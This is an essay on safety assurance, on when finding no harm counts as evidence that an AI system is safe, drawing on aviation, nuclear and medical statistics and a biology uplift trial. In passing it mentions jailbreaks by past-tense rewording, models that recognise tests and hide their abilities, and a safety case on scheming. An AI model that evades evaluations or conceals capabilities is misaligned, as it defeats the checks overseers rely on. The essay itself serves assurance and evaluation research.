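# Absence of evidence and evidence of absence in safety assurance: what aviation, nuclear power and process safety teach about unmeasured AI harms

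## What does it mean for an AI harm to be unmeasured?

Safety assurance means gathering good grounds for claiming that a system is safe enough to use. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies have done this for decades under regulatory oversight, and AI developers now do a version of it. They look for signs of harm before they release a model and for as long as people use it. They publish some of their results, and often report that they found no signs of harm.

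Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot, and the manager who has to approve it receives a summary that lists "no cases found" for two possible harms. The first is dangerous advice about mixing medicines, which staff looked for by running 10,000 tests written to draw it out. The second is that months of daily use may leave lonely people more isolated, and the company has no test for this, no monitor and no form on which anyone could report it.

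The two lines look alike but should be treated differently. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice in one of every thousand conversations about medicine, and the tests caught it each time, staff would have seen about ten cases in 10,000 tests. The line about isolation would be the same whether the chatbot isolated none of its users or a fifth of them, because nobody looked for it. If a manager takes both lines as reassurance, the easiest way to get a clean record is not to look. The company can argue about whether 10,000 medicine tests were enough, but for isolation it must first find a way to look, or decide what to do without one.

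Absence of evidence means that nobody has recorded a sign of the harm, whether or not anyone looked. Evidence of absence means that a search found no sign of the harm and would probably have found one if the harm were present. Both lines in the summary report an absence of evidence, but only the medicine tests offer evidence of absence. The strength of that evidence depends largely on the detection probability, the chance that a test or monitor registers a harm that is present. A harm is uninstrumented when no test, monitor or reporting channel in use would register it if it occurred. An uninstrumented harm may not exist. The chatbot may isolate nobody, but the company has no grounds for saying so.

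Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, give four reasons why failures of this sort go unnoticed once AI systems are in ordinary use. The failures look like normal operation. They arise between components (a model, the documents it retrieves, the person who signs off), so no single output looks wrong. They build up over time. And they can weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them, as when a reviewer who has approved a long run of correct answers stops checking. This last mechanism is the worst for anyone interpreting a clean record, because the chance of detecting a failure falls while the record stays clean. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework and do not estimate how common such failures are.

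### Four states of a harm category

Many cases lie between the medicine tests and the isolation question. A category of harm can be in one of four states, and "no cases found" can be true in any of them: nobody has thought of the harm; somebody has thought of it but nobody has tested for it; the developer has tested for it with a weak instrument; or the developer has tested for it with a strong one.

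Few standard safety tests can detect harms that nobody has thought of. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule) by what their designers already knew. In 170 of them, the designers had defined the risk beforehand and usually fixed the triggers too. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that people anticipate but do not yet understand well, and 5 cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented elsewhere but seldom treat as safety matters. Only 2 could reveal something wholly unforeseen. One used a language model to write the tests, and the other let several AI agents interact, which led to herding among them. The count covers published benchmarks, so it is little guide to what developers do in private. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue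 in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that models learn so differently from people that they may have abilities no human tester would think to check.

Harms that are well known in the field but that few developers report on are easier to document. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued when they released models. Scores ran from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven categories, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. About 8 per cent of the developers' reports mentioned working conditions. One interviewee at a commercial developer said of bias that "it's not a priority right now".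 Reporting on a category can also get worse over time. Meta described its bias evaluations in some detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

These scores measure what developers published. A company may have run a test without publishing the result, and an outsider cannot tell that company from one that never tested. Sometimes the developer later discloses whether it tested. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that it had no release test for flattery before it released the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

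A weak test is more misleading than no test, because it produces a number. In an example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team then gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, and it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. The 5 per cent had badly understated what the model could do, which is why Barnett and Thiergart treat such results as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

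A harm can also go unmeasured because the scoring misses it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) studied AI agents that act inside a software environment, where evidence of harm may be in the log of what the agent did and said or in the things it altered. In two test environments, a language model that read only the log caught 53 per cent of the confirmed harms. When the researchers added a second judge that inspected the altered environment, the two together caught 94 per cent. In a third environment the gain was smaller, from 67 to 77 per cent. These percentages cover only confirmed harms, so they leave out any harm that everyone missed.

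To know that an instrument is strong, a developer has to know roughly how often it would register the harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends measuring this with a positive control, which is a model that certainly has the dangerous ability. Testers try their procedure on it to see how often the procedure works. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate, so a reader of a published safety report usually cannot tell a strong instrument from a weak one. The benchmarks themselves are little help, since only 72 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed state their blind spots. An instrument is also strong only for a particular harm, so the 10,000 medicine tests could be excellent and still have no bearing on isolation.

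### How a developer comes to notice a harm

Developers usually start with evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour that they mostly run before release. Staff give the model questions or tasks, and people or another model score the answers. Anyone can repeat an evaluation, but it measures only what its questions or tasks cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. It also describes models that became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers tuned them to sound warmer. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

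Evaluations also tend to start with an empty memory, whereas a personalised assistant adapts to its user over weeks. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that simulated tests can miss harms that emerge only from this adaptation. Another problem is that some models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

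Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model. The team changes its approach as the model responds, so it can find faults that nobody listed in advance. The results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, because teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. A team that spends a week trying to make a model misbehave is also unlikely to see how the model affects a contented user over a year.

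After release, developers can monitor the system in use, often with automated filters that flag messages matching a known pattern. Monitoring examines real conversations instead of invented ones, which is a large gain. But someone has to specify the pattern first, and a filter that judges one message at a time will miss harm that develops slowly. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from public reports. One concerns a fourteen-year-old boy who formed a relationship over several months with a persona on the chatbot service Character.AI and died by suicide. They point out that a series of exchanges can end in harm even if no single exchange crosses a safety threshold.

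Harms spread over many people's conversations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a chatbot gives women slightly more timid salary advice than it gives men, no single answer will look wrong, and the difference will show only when somebody compares thousands of answers. If a model's weights are public, the original developer may not see the conversations at all, because other people run the copies.

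User reports (complaints, low ratings, messages to support staff) depend on a person noticing the harm, connecting it with the product and taking the trouble to report it. Someone who mistakes a plausible wrong answer for a right one sees no reason to complain. User reports are even less likely to capture harm to people who never used the product. In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. Jiao and colleagues observe that safeguards aimed at the user could not address this case. The users had no reason to complain because the app did what they wanted, and the girls they harmed were not users. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a similar wide gap in AI ethics measures generally, between where people take measurements and where harm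 occurs.

Incident reports fill only part of that gap. Several public databases collect cases in which an AI system has harmed someone, whether or not that person was a user, but they largely record what journalists cover, which is skewed towards big companies and the English-speaking world. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with what the companies involved had told the US securities regulator. The companies had reported 33, under 2 per cent. Those filings exist to inform investors, so the figure doesn't fully measure how candid companies are, but it does suggest that the companies that know most contribute little to the public record.

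According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), many types of harm have no data source good enough to show a change from one period to the next. Attackers whose attempts fail also have no reason to announce them. Other harms go uncounted because they don't fit the classification scheme. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a ranking of security weaknesses in language-model software with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the scheme. They included wrongful identifications by facial recognition and discriminatory hiring tools, harms that a count of language-model weaknesses would leave out.

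The children's data show how easily a zero in such records can mislead. Jiao and colleagues used a coding scheme that includes desensitisation, and none of their 1,331 incidents falls under it, but AI products may still desensitise children. The researchers warn that public reporting is more likely to capture sudden events that can lead to a lawsuit or a headline than harms that accumulate in private.

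### Why aviation, nuclear power and process safety are useful comparisons

Aviation, nuclear power and process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants and refineries) had to work out what an absence of recorded accidents means long before AI developers did. Their worst accidents are so rare that a company can operate for decades without one, and nobody can wait for an accident to learn whether a design is safe. Engineers and regulators have therefore had to decide in advance how much evidence is enough. When they got it wrong, public inquiries often documented in detail who had examined the risks, what they had examined, and who had decided not to.

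In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a corroding pipe or a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A hazard analysis systematically lists the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers make one before they decide what to test or guard against, and it is their main defence against harms that nobody has thought of. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety.

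The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody does. Because there is no evidence on the isolation question, this rule decides whether the company can release its chatbot. The company must delay the release if it has to show that the chatbot is safe, but can go ahead if critics have to show that it does harm.

Older industries also rarely base a claim of absence on one kind of evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers note that traditional safety engineers would support such a claim with formal analysis, operating experience, design rationale and independent assessment as well as tests. DeepMind relied almost entirely on behavioural tests.

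AI harms go unmeasured partly because developers have fewer ways to estimate them. Mature industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. An aircraft maker can run pumps until they break to estimate how often they will fail, while a chatbot company has no comparable way to estimate how many of its users will become more isolated.

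## When does finding no harm count as evidence of safety?

A clean test result should lower a manager's estimate of the chance that a harm is present. The estimate should fall further if the test was more likely to find the harm, and the manager can calculate how far using Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability.

Suppose the manager at the chatbot company initially puts the chance of a particular harm at 10 per cent. Imagine 1,000 such chatbots, of which 100 have the harm and 900 do not. A test that catches the harm half the time and never raises a false alarm would pass 50 of the harmful chatbots and all 900 harmless ones. Of the 950 that pass, 50 are harmful, or about 5.3 per cent. If the test instead caught the harm 95 per cent of the time, only 5 of the 905 chatbots that passed would be harmful, or about 0.55 per cent.

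In the general formula, p is the probability before the test, which statisticians call the prior, and s is the detection probability. After a clean result, the probability that the harm is present is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the share of all systems that are harmful but in which no harm is found, and the denominator is the share of all systems in which no harm is found.

If nobody runs the test, s is zero and the formula returns p. All 1,000 chatbots then have a clean record, including the 100 harmful ones, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent. The same is true of the isolation line in the manager's summary.

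| Detection probability | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no test) | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.05% | 0.55% | 4.8% |

A detection probability describes a whole search and is meaningful only for a harm of a stated frequency. The 10,000 medicine tests would almost certainly expose a fault that appears in one conversation in 1,000, but they would have less than a one-in-ten chance of exposing a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000.

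The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the system is harmful, divided by its probability if the system is safe. For a clean result from a test without false alarms, the ratio is 1 − s. A prior of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by 0.05, the ratio for the 95 per cent test, gives odds of 1 to 180. An observation with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is no evidence either way.

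Real tests raise false alarms, and then the ratio is 1 − s divided by 1 − f, where f is the chance of an alarm when the system is acceptable. Kaur uses this to explain why a red team's success rate is a poor guide to how strongly its failures indicate safety. In Kaur's illustrative example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models. If it also succeeds against 10 per cent of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign lowers a 10 per cent prior probability that the model is unsafe to about 1.2 per cent. If it succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, the same failure lowers the prior only to about 6.9 per cent, and at 90 per cent the prior does not change.

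### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

Finding no harm is not evidence of safety, according to the familiar slogan that Altman and Bland (1995) applied to clinical trials in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Doctors called a trial "negative" if it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. Many of these trials were too small to reliably detect even large differences. Of 71 "negative" trials from one leading journal in 1978–9, only 30 per cent were large enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent difference in effectiveness.

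One trial compared the drug octreotide with another treatment for bleeding veins. The researchers reported a calculation that called for 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. At the usual threshold, a trial also reaches significance about 5 per cent of the time when the treatments do not differ. A significant result was therefore about equally likely whether or not the difference existed, so the negative result had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was almost no evidence that the difference was absent.

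Many separate trials can fail to detect the same real effect. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in heart-attack patients, only five had statistically significant results, but the combined data showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the many non-significant results for a long delay before doctors recognised the value of streptokinase. They advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all.

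The slogan is also right when nobody has looked for evidence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If the owner never looks outside, the chance of seeing tracks is about zero whether or not a bear has visited, so not seeing any is no evidence either way. Stephens says the same of a drug whose harmful side effects nobody has looked for.

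If the owner does look and the snow is smooth, however, the slogan is wrong. A bear would probably have left tracks, so their absence is a good reason to think that no bear came. *The Bayes Who Wasn't There*, a blog post, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's stronger claim that in probability theory "absence of evidence is always evidence of absence". Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates one might hold after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose the prior is 10 per cent and the test catches half of all cases, with no false alarms. An alarm has a 5 per cent chance and would raise the estimate to 100 per cent, while a clean result has a 95 per cent chance and would lower it to 5.3 per cent. The weighted average is 10 per cent. If an alarm would raise the estimate, a clean result has to lower it at least slightly. By the same reasoning, a company that has made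 sure no evidence could alarm it has no grounds for reassurance when no alarm comes.

Finding no harm is therefore always some evidence of safety if the search could have found harm, but that evidence can be very weak. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses missing fossils as an example in a 2009 paper on absence of evidence. Suppose an animal had one chance in a thousand of leaving a fossil that somebody would later find. The likelihood ratio for finding no fossil is then 0.999, meaning that this result is almost as likely if the animal existed as if it didn't. Sober thinks the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false in such cases but does little harm, because such a small difference is easy to treat as zero. Palaeontologists once thought the coelacanth, a large fish, had died out in the age of the dinosaurs because later rocks held no trace of it, but somebody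 caught one off South Africa in 1938.

The slogan's earliest known appearance in print is from 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell, while defending the idea that an ice sheet had once reached part of England. Two years later, Bell argued from missing evidence. If the sea had once covered the land, he wrote, it would have left traces all over the country, and it had not. His argument was consistent with the slogan because the missing traces of an entire sea are harder to explain away than a single missing ridge of glacial debris.

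Matthew Brewer, a philosopher of geology, defends treating missing evidence as evidence of absence even when the evidence was unlikely to turn up, because the assumption gives researchers something definite to test. That makes sense in studying when the Earth's plates began to move, where a wrong assumption wastes some geologists' time. It makes less sense for a product, because if a company releases a chatbot on the provisional assumption that it isolates nobody, and the assumption is wrong, the users are harmed.

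### How selection changes the answer

So far the manager has known what the search covered and has seen every result, but often neither is true. In an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, which Sober discusses, a fisherman uses a net that lets small fish through. He catches only large fish, but this is no evidence that the lake holds only large fish, because he would catch only large fish even if the lake also held many small ones.

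Test questions can work like that net. Suppose the company runs its medicine tests only in English, and thinks that any dangerous fault is equally likely to appear only in English or only in other languages. A test that catches 95 per cent of English faults then has about a 48 per cent chance of catching a dangerous fault in any language. A clean result lowers a 10 per cent prior probability of such a fault to 5.5 per cent, rather than the 0.55 per cent it would reach if the test caught 95 per cent of faults in all languages. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Without some argument linking the two, a clean result on the test prompts sets no upper limit on the rate of harm in ordinary use. The prompts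 were designed to resemble real attacks, and the comparison does not show how closely they do.

Selective reporting can do more damage than selective testing. Suppose a company runs five independent tests, each with a 50 per cent chance of catching the harm if it exists. If all five come out clean, a 10 per cent prior probability of harm falls to about 0.35 per cent. But if the company would have published any one clean test and kept quiet about the rest, a reader who sees one clean test has learned only that at least one of the five was clean. A harmful system would produce at least one clean test 97 per cent of the time, so the reader's estimate should fall only to 9.7 per cent, even though the company could truthfully publish the same sentence in both cases.

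An outsider who hears nothing is in a still weaker position, because a harm becomes public only if somebody finds it and then discloses it. If the company would find the harm 95 per cent of the time but disclose it only 30 per cent of the time, the public's detection probability is 0.95 × 0.3, or about 29 per cent. Starting from a 10 per cent prior, a member of the public who hears nothing should lower the probability of harm to 7.4 per cent, while the company's own staff, who know the test found nothing, can lower it to 0.55 per cent.

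Stephens handles such cases by requiring people to consider everything they know, including how the evidence reached them. In his example, a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. Smooth snow is then equally likely with or without a bear, so anyone who knows about the friend should stop treating it as reassuring.

### Testing the test

All these figures depend on s, so a company that guesses s can pick a value that gives the answer it wants. If s is really 50 per cent, guessing 95 per cent makes a clean result look about ten times more reassuring than it is. The company can instead measure s by running the test on cases where the harm is known to be present and counting how many it catches.

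Software engineers estimate the detection probability, s, by planting known bugs in a program and asking testers who do not know where they are to find them. If the testers find 48 of 50, the estimate of s for bugs of that kind is 96 per cent. Fifty is a small sample, though, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 86 to just over 99 per cent. A clean search lowers a 10 per cent prior to 0.4 per cent if s is 96 per cent, but only to 1.5 per cent if s is 86 per cent. A cautious company would use the lower figure for s. Airports test screeners the same way, using X-ray software that inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag.

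For AI models, Kaur's positive control takes the place of the planted faults. The company also needs the opposite control, an acceptable model, to learn how often the procedure raises a false alarm. Kaur considers the false-alarm rate the harder of the two to estimate, because someone must first establish that the model is acceptable, and suggests using an upper limit where no good estimate exists.

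Isolation needs a different sort of known case, because nobody should make people lonely to calibrate a monitor. The company could ask volunteers about their social lives at the start and end of six months and identify those who had withdrawn from friends. Checking how many people its monitor had flagged in that group, and how many among those whose social lives had not changed, would give it both s and f. Showing that the chatbot had caused the withdrawal would require a comparison group.

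Planted faults are useful only to the extent that they resemble real ones. People can plant only the bugs they think of, and bugs that come easily to mind are probably easier to find than others. Testers could therefore catch every planted bug and still miss a kind that nobody thought of. Similarly, a detection rate measured on a cooperative model may overstate how much testers would detect in a model that recognises tests and hides its abilities.

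### A null result from a biology laboratory

A recent trial shows how much a careful search for harm can leave unanswered. Before it began, people had good reason to worry that AI could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. An OpenAI model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to one of the trial's researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Nobody knew whether the model's skill at answering these questions would help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

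Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with harmless materials on tasks that together imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

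Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but so few people completed the tasks that this ratio is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At that confidence level, the trial rules out a tripling of the completion rate, but not a doubling or a fall by two thirds.

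The absolute difference between the groups was more tightly bounded, at −1.4 percentage points with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and the trial clearly excludes a gap that large (21.6 points). But the planned increase was also slightly more than a doubling, and a doubling is still possible. The same result can therefore seem like strong or weak evidence, depending on whether the reader considers the absolute or the relative difference.

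The low completion rates also reduced the trial's chance of detecting an effect. With about 75 people in each group, the plan gave a 90 per cent chance of detecting the expected difference. Hong and colleagues later recalculated using the internet group's actual completion rate, and put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at about 36 per cent, and a tripling at about 73 per cent. In the formula these are values of s, with a false-alarm rate of up to 5 per cent. Someone who had thought a doubling just as likely as no effect should lower its probability from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent on hearing that the result was not significant. For a tripling, the probability should fall to about 22 per cent. This calculation ignores the actual counts, but it shows roughly how weak the evidence from "no significant difference" is by itself.

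Unlike the headline result, most of the other measures favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The interval for virus production alone reaches 3.29, so the trial cannot exclude even a threefold benefit on that task.

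After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main measure has the same upper limit, so the two are easy to confuse. The pooled estimate is for a hypothetical average task and depends on the model's assumption that the tasks have something in common. It supports the conclusion that AI gave at most a modest benefit on average, but does not show that AI gave none.

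A different measure can show a large effect where this one showed nothing significant. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies are compatible because answering a question about a procedure is a different skill from carrying it out by hand. But citing the laboratory trial as showing that AI does not help beginners with biology extends its result to outcomes it did not measure.

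### Can one always imagine an undetected harm?

A developer might object that this reasoning makes safety impossible to establish. However much the developer tests, a critic can suggest another harm that the tests would have missed, and under the formula the clean record is no evidence against that harm.

When s is zero, a clean record leaves the estimate of harm unchanged, but that does not make the harm likely, and the critic has to justify the original estimate. Suppose someone suggests that the chatbot makes its users left-handed. No one has tested for this, so the prior stays at one in many millions, and no one needs to test for it because there is no plausible way it could happen. There is a plausible way a chatbot could cause isolation, since people have a limited number of free evenings and a companion that is always available and never bored could plausibly take up time that would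 have gone to friends. That is a reason to take the question seriously, though it falls well short of showing that the harm occurs.

A company that calls isolation unlikely should give reasons too, which might come from studies of similar products, what is known about how the harm would arise, or the record of earlier predictions. People can state a prior in advance and check it against the results later. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of respondents' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.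 Because they saw both at once, the trial may explain only part of the narrowing.

Failure to think of any further harms can be some evidence that there are none. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén considers a similar problem in science, the possibility that a successful theory has an equally good rival no one has yet conceived. Dellsén argues that the probability of this depends on factors such as how scientists organise their work and how long ago the theory appeared. If many capable people have had the time and motive to find a rival, their failure is some evidence that none exists. A new AI product does badly by this standard. If three employees spent an afternoon listing possible harms, their search had a low probability of detecting any given harm, so a harm's absence from their list is only weak evidence that the product doesn't cause it.

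Small prior probabilities can also add up. If a company has left 200 possible harms untested, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is about 87 per cent. The company can reasonably decline to investigate any one of them, but it would be wrong to say that probably none of them is real.

Kaur sets how low the estimated odds of harm must be by comparing how bad it would be to release an unsafe model with how bad an unnecessary delay would be. If the unsafe release is 100 times as bad, the company should release the model only when the odds of harm are 1 to 100 or lower. With a 10 per cent prior, a clean result meets that standard if the test had a detection probability of at least 91 per cent. With no test, the odds stay at 1 to 9, about eleven times too high. The company could then meet the standard only by justifying a prior of about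 1 per cent or less.

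## How much trouble-free operation shows that a harm is rare?

A clean test cannot show that a harm never happens, but it can limit how often it does. Suppose a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, and a developer tests n conversations chosen at random and independently. The chance that all n come out clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians discard any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value left is the 95 per cent upper bound, which is the solution of

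(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who claimed to have had no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations.

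Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example was a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent then described 167 patients, none of whom had reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The old agent would also have produced no reactions in 167 patients about 78 per cent of the time, so the report gave little reason to switch.

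A developer who finds no harm in 1,000 test conversations can put the rate of harm at no more than 0.3 per cent. If the chatbot handles 100 million conversations a week, the number of harmful ones could be anywhere from zero to 300,000. To lower that upper limit to ten a week, the developer would need to run 30 million tests without finding a harm.

The rule also assumes that the grader recognises every harmful conversation. If the grader notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6 per cent, because 1,000 conversations then carry as much information as 500 perfectly graded ones. If the grader would notice none, the tests provide no bound.

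After release, AI developers can collect evidence faster than most other industries. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a week handles 30 million in about two days, far more than any test budget allows. But if the true rate of harm equals the bound, about three people will be harmed in those two days. The advantage is also smaller for slow harms. If isolation takes six months to develop, one trial is one user over six months, so 1,000 users who hold 200 conversations each supply 1,000 trials rather than 200,000.

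### What it would take to show one failure in a billion hours

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and industrial plants, where the required failure rate could be as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident an observer should be in a program that has run for t0 hours without failing. They assumed that the program fails at some constant but unknown rate λ, and that the observer starts out treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After the clean run, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt0), so high rates drop out quickly. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over the rates that remain gives

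t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing, and a 9 per cent chance of running for another 10,000. An observer who wants to be 95 per cent sure of the next 1,000 hours must first see 19,000 failure-free hours. The observer must see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before the program has an even chance of running for another billion without failing.

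Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody is quite as ignorant as the formula assumes, so they also worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand. In one of their examples, the observer wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours without failure that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before the test, which raises it by only about four percentage points.

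Running many copies at once shortens the testing time, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies continuously would wait 114,000 years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

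Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed six bugs from one program, and its failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the last. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testers first find the bugs that show up most often, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

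The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that testing cannot show whether failures are independent in very reliable systems. If joint failures came once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show none, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate about 300-fold. An AI developer who puts a filter behind a model faces the same difficulty, because the two miss rates can be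 multiplied only if prompts that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter.

Looking back after almost twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate enormous amounts of testing, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the software that checked the results was correct. They also explained that they had not set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, beyond which nobody could justify a claim, although other writers had commonly credited them with one. They had set no limit because what an engineer can justify depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

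### Where the missing confidence can come from

If testing cannot provide enough confidence, the rest has to come from other knowledge about the system. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use the contrast agent to show how much such knowledge can matter. Suppose doctors had expected the new agent to carry about the same risk as the old one, 0.15 per cent, and had been 95 per cent sure that its risk was below 0.75 per cent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper bound would then be 0.11 per cent instead of 1.8 per cent. Most of that improvement comes from the doctors' expectations, so the new bound is only as trustworthy as those expectations.

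Winkler and his co-authors also warn that an upper bound is not always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's false-alarm rate were 3 in 13,000, the upper bound given by the rule of three, the baby would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of having the disorder. When they included what medical experts knew about the test, the chance rose to about 5 per cent. Similarly, a developer who assumes the worst about a monitor's false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss a real alarm.

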